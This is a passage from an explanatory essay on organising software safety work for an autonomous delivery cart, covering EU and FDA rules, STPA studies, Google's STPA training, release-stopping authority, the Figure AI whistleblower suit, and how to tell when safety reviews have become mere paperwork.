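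The directive makes poor records risky, although it does not require companies to monitor their products. If a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company can prove otherwise. A dated list of assumptions, checks and decisions would help the cart company defend itself, but the list would count against the company if it had seen the braking delay rise and done nothing.

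The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and would probably cover the cart. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change, made after sale, that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates or increases a danger, so that new protective measures are needed. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine or part, including a new risk assessment. A supermarket that bought a cart and changed its software to make it go faster could take on those duties. The regulation also requires machines to keep a record of each version of safety software for five years after installation.

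Since December 2022, American law has let medical-device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. FDA's non-binding guidance for devices that use AI asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

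The cart's builders could borrow this idea, even though the cart is not a medical device. They might agree with the city council that they can adjust the leaf filter between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds if the cart passes the braking test each time, and that any other change to the braking needs a new review. Such a plan suits changes that engineers can describe beforehand. It would have been little use to Abiomed for the restart error, because engineers can't plan a repair for a fault they haven't foreseen.

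## Who does the analysis and who can stop a release

An update to the cart gets a proper review only if somebody notices that it needs one, has time to do the work and can hold the update back if the result is bad. One person might do all of this in a small company, but in a larger one the work usually falls to several people with different managers and deadlines, and one person's finding may not reach the others.

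### Three ways to organise the work

A company can set up a separate safety department, put a safety specialist in each product team, or train its developers to do the analysis with an expert's help. Researchers have compared methods of analysis far more than they have compared these arrangements, so the table below is based mostly on cases and on reasoning about the cart.

| Arrangement | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
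|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety department | Dangers that cross team boundaries, such as new video software that slows the brakes | Small changes and workarounds that nobody writes down | Full-time salaries, and delays while teams wait for a review |
| Specialist in each product team | Risky changes, while people are still discussing them | Dangers between teams, and assumptions she has come to share with her colleagues | One salary per team |
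| Trained developers with expert help | Flaws in the program's logic, often before anyone has built it | Their own assumptions, and dangers outside the software | Training time, and the hours of a few experts |

A safety department that reads only the specification might see the cart's half-second leaf filter described as "filters sensor noise" and approve it. A specialist who sits with the team would probably hear someone complain about leaves, and could ask how long the filter waits. The developer who wrote the filter knows how long it waits, but she also knows why, so the delay looks reasonable to her.

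Distance can do worse damage than this, as with the Nimrod safety case that few people at the aircraft's home base had heard of.

Thomas recommends 40 hours of training per developer, so training ten developers takes 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. If only two of them go on to use the method, that is 200 hours of training for each developer who uses it. Google's experience suggests that such low uptake is a realistic worry.

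### A safety specialist in an agile team

Agile teams build a product in short cycles, often two weeks long, and expect the design to keep changing. STPA suits this because it can start from a sketch. *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development* (Wang and Wagner, 2018) proposes putting a safety analyst in the team to carry it out. The safety analyst then meets a developer and a business analyst, who represents the customer, to turn each unsafe command into a test.

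They write the test in a fixed form taken from behaviour-driven development (BDD), a way of describing software by examples of what it should do. For the cart, one might read:

- **Given** that the cart is travelling at 6 km/h on a dry pavement,
- **when** the lower sensor reports a person and the upper sensor reports a clear path,
- **then** the brakes start to act within 0.6 seconds.

An operator or a teacher could read this and object to it, which is much harder to do with program code.

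Wang and Wagner tried the idea on 44 students at the University of Stuttgart. Half wrote BDD tests, which a computer could run. The other half used ordinary acceptance testing, writing their criteria in plain text and checking the program by hand. The programs controlled small Lego vehicles and contained faults that the researchers had planted. Every student received an STPA report listing 30 unsafe commands, so the experiment compared two ways of testing and can't show whether STPA works better in an agile team than another kind of analysis.

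The two groups did not differ significantly in how fast they worked, how much of the code they tested or how well their tests found faults. The only improvement was in communication, which the BDD students rated about 1.2 on average on a scale from −2 to +2, while the others rated it about 0. Students gave these ratings in a questionnaire after playing the developer and the business analyst for 15 minutes each, so the ratings are evidence that the conversations felt clearer.

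The comparison may have been unfair to BDD. Teams are supposed to write BDD tests before the code, but the students received finished programs. They also spent between a quarter and half of their time on the tool's rules for naming and arranging tests. The fault-finding scores are also hard to interpret, because such a score is normally the share of planted faults that the tests catch, yet some of the published values are above 1.

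In a small trial beforehand, six master's students found the full STPA report too complicated to use, so Wang and Wagner removed the accidents and hazards and kept only the unsafe commands and the variables and rules behind them. The cart's developers would probably want the same short version, but each entry should keep its label, such as H-1, so that someone who wants to delete a test can find out what the test protects against.

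People who build machine-learning products have similar worries about time. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 of them about how they manage social and ethical risks, and asked for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. The interviews suggested that both methods could give this work a useful structure, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Because the study collected only first reactions to the methods, it can't show whether people would keep using them.

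### Why Google took up STPA

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have made the best-documented attempt to train developers. Nearly all the public information about the programme comes from Google employees who run or promote it.

For years these engineers relied on error budgets. Under an error budget, a team can release changes as fast as it likes until its service has failed by an agreed amount, such as one request in a thousand over a month. It then has to stop until the service recovers. In an article for USENIX, a computer systems association, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss explain that error budgets suited simple web services but don't suit privacy breaches or lost data, where the acceptable number is zero. Google's systems had also become too complicated for its usual diagrams, some of which had more than 100 boxes.

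Google first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). Google analyses past incidents with the companion method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Engineers using CAST look for the controls that should have prevented an outage and work out why each was ineffective. Engineers often work backwards to a "root cause" instead, but where they stop is subjective. They could choose the moment when the servers went down, the change that overloaded them, or the decision years earlier to automate the change. Google lists one CAST analysis of an incident in which Google Maps displayed the wrong city names.

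#### The quota that shrank

The USENIX article illustrates the approach with an outage in 2021. Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources, and a program reduces the quota of any service that seems to be using less than its share. The program received far too low a usage figure for one critical service, so it correctly followed its rule and scheduled a much smaller quota.

The program's designers had foreseen that a reduction might be wrong, so they made the program wait several weeks before applying it, to give somebody time to object. But nobody received a message about the pending change. When the wait ended, the program cut the quota and the service failed.

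Google's engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas but had paid much less attention to the information going into it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report the same pattern in other systems. They also report that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each have found hundreds of scenarios, which Google could deal with before they caused an outage. They don't say how many of these were serious. The quota example is also weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because a well-known outage is easy to explain.

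#### The road that stayed open

The road-closure project is better evidence, because the engineers found seven flaws before the system existed. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein explains that five engineers took part and that the time included fixing the flaws, which meant only rewriting a document. Klein first asked the developers for only an hour and a half. They found three flaws in that session and asked for another.

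One flaw concerned the way the program decided which closures to add to Google Maps. It would go wrong like this:

1. A new file arrives, listing 25th Street as closed for a parade.
2. The program compares it with the previous file, notices the new closure and tries to add it to the map.
3. The attempt fails, perhaps because of a network error.
4. The next file arrives, and it also lists 25th Street as closed.
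5. The program compares the two files, finds no difference and does nothing.

The street stays open on the map, and drivers follow their directions into the parade. The designers had assumed that the previous file always matched the map. They fixed this by having the program check the map directly.

The example begins with a failed request, so Klein and colleagues are not quite right to present it as a case in which no component failed, but the design turned a brief failure into a permanent one. Readers can follow the logic and confirm the flaw, which makes the example more convincing than a count of scenarios. The cart could have the same problem if the fleet server sent a speed limit only when the limit changed. If a cart missed that message outside a school, the server would never resend it.

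### How Google changed its course

Google's training began in 2021 with a class of 40 people. Holthaus describes what went wrong afterwards in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, which is unusually frank for a company blog post.

| What Google tried | What happened | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with standard examples, such as the Mars Polar Lander | Engineers found them interesting but couldn't see how they applied to software | Added examples from Google's own systems |
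| A two-day workshop on drawing control structures | The seven participants brought seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each | Taught all the steps of STPA, with a one-hour class on each |
| A three-day workshop on the whole method | It filled up within days, but only about half of those who had registered came | Offered talks of 30 and 60 minutes first, so that the keenest people would sign up |
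| The same workshop, for those who did come | They enjoyed it, but most never tried STPA on their own systems | Began making short videos with homework, in which developers analyse their own system as they learn |

The workshop for seven shows that the number of experts limits how many analyses a company can check, however many developers it trains. An expert can teach a method to a large class, but she has to understand each developer's product to judge whether the developer has drawn the right diagram.

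Holthaus doesn't report whether the videos worked. By then, Google had the more modest aim of getting developers to make a good start by themselves, so that an expert who joined later could finish faster. This division of labour is sensible for the cart's company. In an afternoon, a braking engineer can list her own commands and the information behind them, and the expert can then focus on the scenarios the engineer overlooked.

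Holthaus also found that engineers responded most to the idea that they should design the information coming back to a program as carefully as the commands going out. Most had never been asked to do this. Snover, a senior Google engineer, has noticed that teams often fall silent when he asks the more basic question of what goal their system is supposed to achieve.

### What Google leaves out

Google rarely completes an STPA. On Google's podcast, Klein says that his teams usually do about 20% of one, because by then they have found so many problems that they stop to fix them. The road-closure team examined about a fifth of its control structure. Snover contrasts this with the version taught at MIT, which people use on nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where they have to address every scenario.

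Klein's team also ranks problems without estimating how likely they are. It considers how many ways a loss could happen and, above all, how much effort the repair would take. The team charts each repair by effort and impact and puts the easy, effective ones first.

These changes make sense for a map, where many errors cause only a traffic jam, but they carry more risk for the cart. If a team finds seven flaws in a fifth of the design, the rest probably contains some too, and one of them might break somebody's hip. Ranking by cost can also leave the most dangerous problem until last because it is expensive to fix. The cart's team could copy Google's short first session, which is a good way to win over busy developers. It should then finish the analysis for every command that could injure someone before releasing the carts.

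Klein says that the road-closure incident "never happened" because his team used STPA. The flaw would have caused trouble if it had reached the finished system, but tests might have caught it first. Google's account shows that STPA can find real flaws in pure software, and the company openly reports how few people carried on after the training. But Google has published no comparison of outages in teams with and without STPA, so the account doesn't show how much safer the company's services have become.

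### Independence and the power to stop

A reviewer is independent if the people who gain from a release can't cut her pay, take away her time or rewrite her findings. At its strictest level, ISO 26262 requires the assessor to be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and release authority.

The safety lead's independence conflicts with her need to know what the team is doing. If the cart's safety lead works in another building, she will miss the conversation about leaves. If she reports to the project manager, the person responsible for the launch date decides her pay. A reasonable compromise is for her to sit with the team but report to a director who has no delivery date to meet.

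She also needs the power to stop a release, and the company should put that power in writing before anyone wants to use it. Uber's self-driving programme had no formal safety plan when its car killed Elaine Herzberg, and the AI developers' documents that Carlucci and colleagues examined give nobody the authority to narrow a model's use. The cart company's rule might look like this.

| Decision | Who makes it | Conditions |
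|---|---|---|
| Stop carts that are already in service | Any employee, through the operator on shift | Each cart goes to the safe state for its location, so none stops on a tram track |
| Hold back a release | The safety lead or her deputy | A failed braking test, an indicator past its threshold, or any other reason she puts in writing |
| Overrule the safety lead | One named director | In writing, with a reason, for no more than two weeks |
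| Start again after a stop | The project manager and the safety lead together | Somebody has found the cause and tested the repair |

The company also has to decide what happens if nobody does anything. Google's quota program went ahead unless someone objected, and when nobody did, the result was an outage. The cart's server should block a release until the safety lead has signed it, so that a lost email or a week's holiday causes only a delay.

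Some stops can be automatic. With an error budget, the team agrees on a limit before it is under pressure, so nobody needs the courage to stop a release later. The cart company could set such a limit on its late-braking indicator. If the indicator crossed the limit, the server would accept no new releases except repairs until an engineer had found the reason.

One argument against giving the safety lead a veto is that developers may stop looking for dangers themselves. She may also become too cautious, because people will blame her for an accident but not for the deliveries that a delay prevented. The director can overrule her if she is too cautious, and the written record lets people check who was right.

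Blocking a release can be dangerous if the release contains a repair, such as a fix for a known braking fault. The safety lead therefore needs options besides approving or blocking it, such as restoring an older version, lowering the carts' top speed or taking the carts off the road until the repair is ready.

### The dispute at Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, alleges that the company dismissed him for warning that its robots could seriously hurt people. Figure denies this. Gruendel sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

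Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint. Gruendel alleges that in his first week, in autumn 2024, he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. He says the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his plan to improve safety but told him they disliked written product requirements. If so, he would have had little to test the robots against.

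According to the complaint, Figure showed investors a detailed safety plan and later weakened it. Gruendel says he warned that this could look fraudulent. In July 2025 he tested how hard a robot could hit. He alleges that the force was 20 times the threshold of pain and more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the steel door.

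Gruendel alleges that Figure began work on an emergency stop for the robots and then largely abandoned it. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the French law firm DDG, reports his further claim that the company removed another safety feature because of how it looked, without approval from anyone responsible for safety.

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings. He says the company cited a "change in business direction". A spokesperson later said that Figure had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would disprove his claims in court (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI*).

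The complaint describes a pay rise of $10,000 a year and a note praising Gruendel's work, both from late July. If the note is genuine, Figure will have to explain what changed in five weeks. But someone can be praised and still do part of the job badly, and a complaint contains only the messages that one side chose to quote. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post, cites a public message from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach". That message was about the robot's battery, so it provides little evidence about the force of its arms.

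California law helps Gruendel somewhat. DDG explains that when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. The court will mainly have to decide why Figure dismissed him, and it could do so without ruling on whether the robots were dangerous.

Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote about the case in late 2025, and the published accounts describe no ruling on the allegations. In June 2026, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed a similar suit, alleging that the company dismissed him shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Two lawsuits can't show how common such dismissals are, because most people who lose an argument about safety never sue.

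The cart company can protect itself from a dispute like Figure's without knowing who is right in that case. It could require the board's approval before anyone dismisses the safety lead or cuts her budget, and a written answer to each of her warnings within a week, even if the answer is no. Someone outside the project will then see her warnings if they are sound, and the company will have a record from before any argument began if her work is poor.

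### Roles and meetings for a team of ten

A team of ten is too small to have a safety department, but it can combine parts of all three arrangements. Suppose the cart's team has a project manager, a safety lead, a braking engineer, two other software engineers, a sensor engineer, a purchasing engineer, a tester, a technician and an operations manager.

Each engineer writes the first draft of the analysis for her own part. The safety lead checks the drafts, looks for dangers in how the parts interact and keeps the list of hazards. The tester writes tests for unsafe commands. The operations manager and the technician report what happens on the pavement, including any departures from the instructions. The braking engineer stands in for the safety lead, except on changes to the brakes, when the sensor engineer does.

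| Meeting | Who attends | Length | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review, before anyone writes the code | The engineer, the safety lead, the tester and the technician or operations manager | 90 minutes, about 20 times a year | Which commands could now be unsafe, and what to change |
| Change review | The safety lead, the braking engineer, one software engineer and the operations manager | 30 minutes a week | Which changes reopen part of the analysis |
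| Release decision | The project manager, the safety lead and the tester | 30 minutes a month | Whether to release, limit or hold the update |
| Indicator review | The safety lead and four people who own indicators | One hour a month | Which assumptions are weakening, and who will act |
| Outside challenge | An outsider, the safety lead and three others | Half a day, twice a year | Which claims in the safety case they can't defend |

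These meetings take about 340 hours of staff time a year in total, assuming 50 working weeks and four-hour half-days. That is 2% of the team's time if each of the ten members works 1,700 hours a year. The analysis will take much longer, especially in the first year, and the safety lead will probably need to work on it full time until the launch.

After months of work on the hazard list, the safety lead will find it as hard as any developer to see what is missing. An engineer from another company, hired for a few days a year, can review her work independently. The company should let this engineer choose what to examine and send the findings straight to the director.

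The obvious weak point in this plan is that the project manager, who wants to launch, attends the release decision. The table gives the safety lead the final decision, subject to the director, but she still has to say no to a colleague she is friendly with. It helps if the tester presents the results before anyone mentions the launch date.

### When the process becomes paperwork

A team can hold all of these meetings and still change nothing. Signs of this are usually easy to find in the team's records, though each can have an innocent explanation.

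| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The team finishes its analysis after freezing the design | Compare the date of the first hazard list with the date of the design's approval | The company bought the design from somebody else |
| No finding has ever changed a release | Count the releases that the team held, altered or limited in the past year | Developers repaired the problems earlier, at the design review |
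| Actions have no owner | Pick ten at random and find out who is doing each one, and by when | The owner has just left |
| Operators have never seen the analysis | Ask one what she should do when her images arrive late | She started this week |

The release record is the best evidence of whether a team will stop a release when it should. Suppose one release in five contains a problem serious enough to hold it back. The chance that 12 releases in a row contain no such problem is 0.8¹², or about 7%. A team that held back none of its 12 releases in a year has probably been lucky, found its problems earlier or stopped looking, and the minutes of its design reviews should show which.

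It is better for a manager to read a few findings in full and trace what each one changed than to set a target, such as two held releases a year. People would soon meet the target by holding two harmless releases.

Actions without owners are an easier problem to fix. An entry such as "The software team will look into the braking delay" makes no particular person responsible and sets no deadline. Each entry should name one person and a due date, and the safety lead should treat an overdue action on a serious hazard as grounds for holding the next release.

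The company can also test the process. Once a year, the outsider could prepare a fake release that the server can't send to any cart, with a 0.8-second braking delay hidden in its test results. Only the outsider and the director would know it was fake. If everyone signs the release, the team should find out who read the results and what each signer expected someone else to check.
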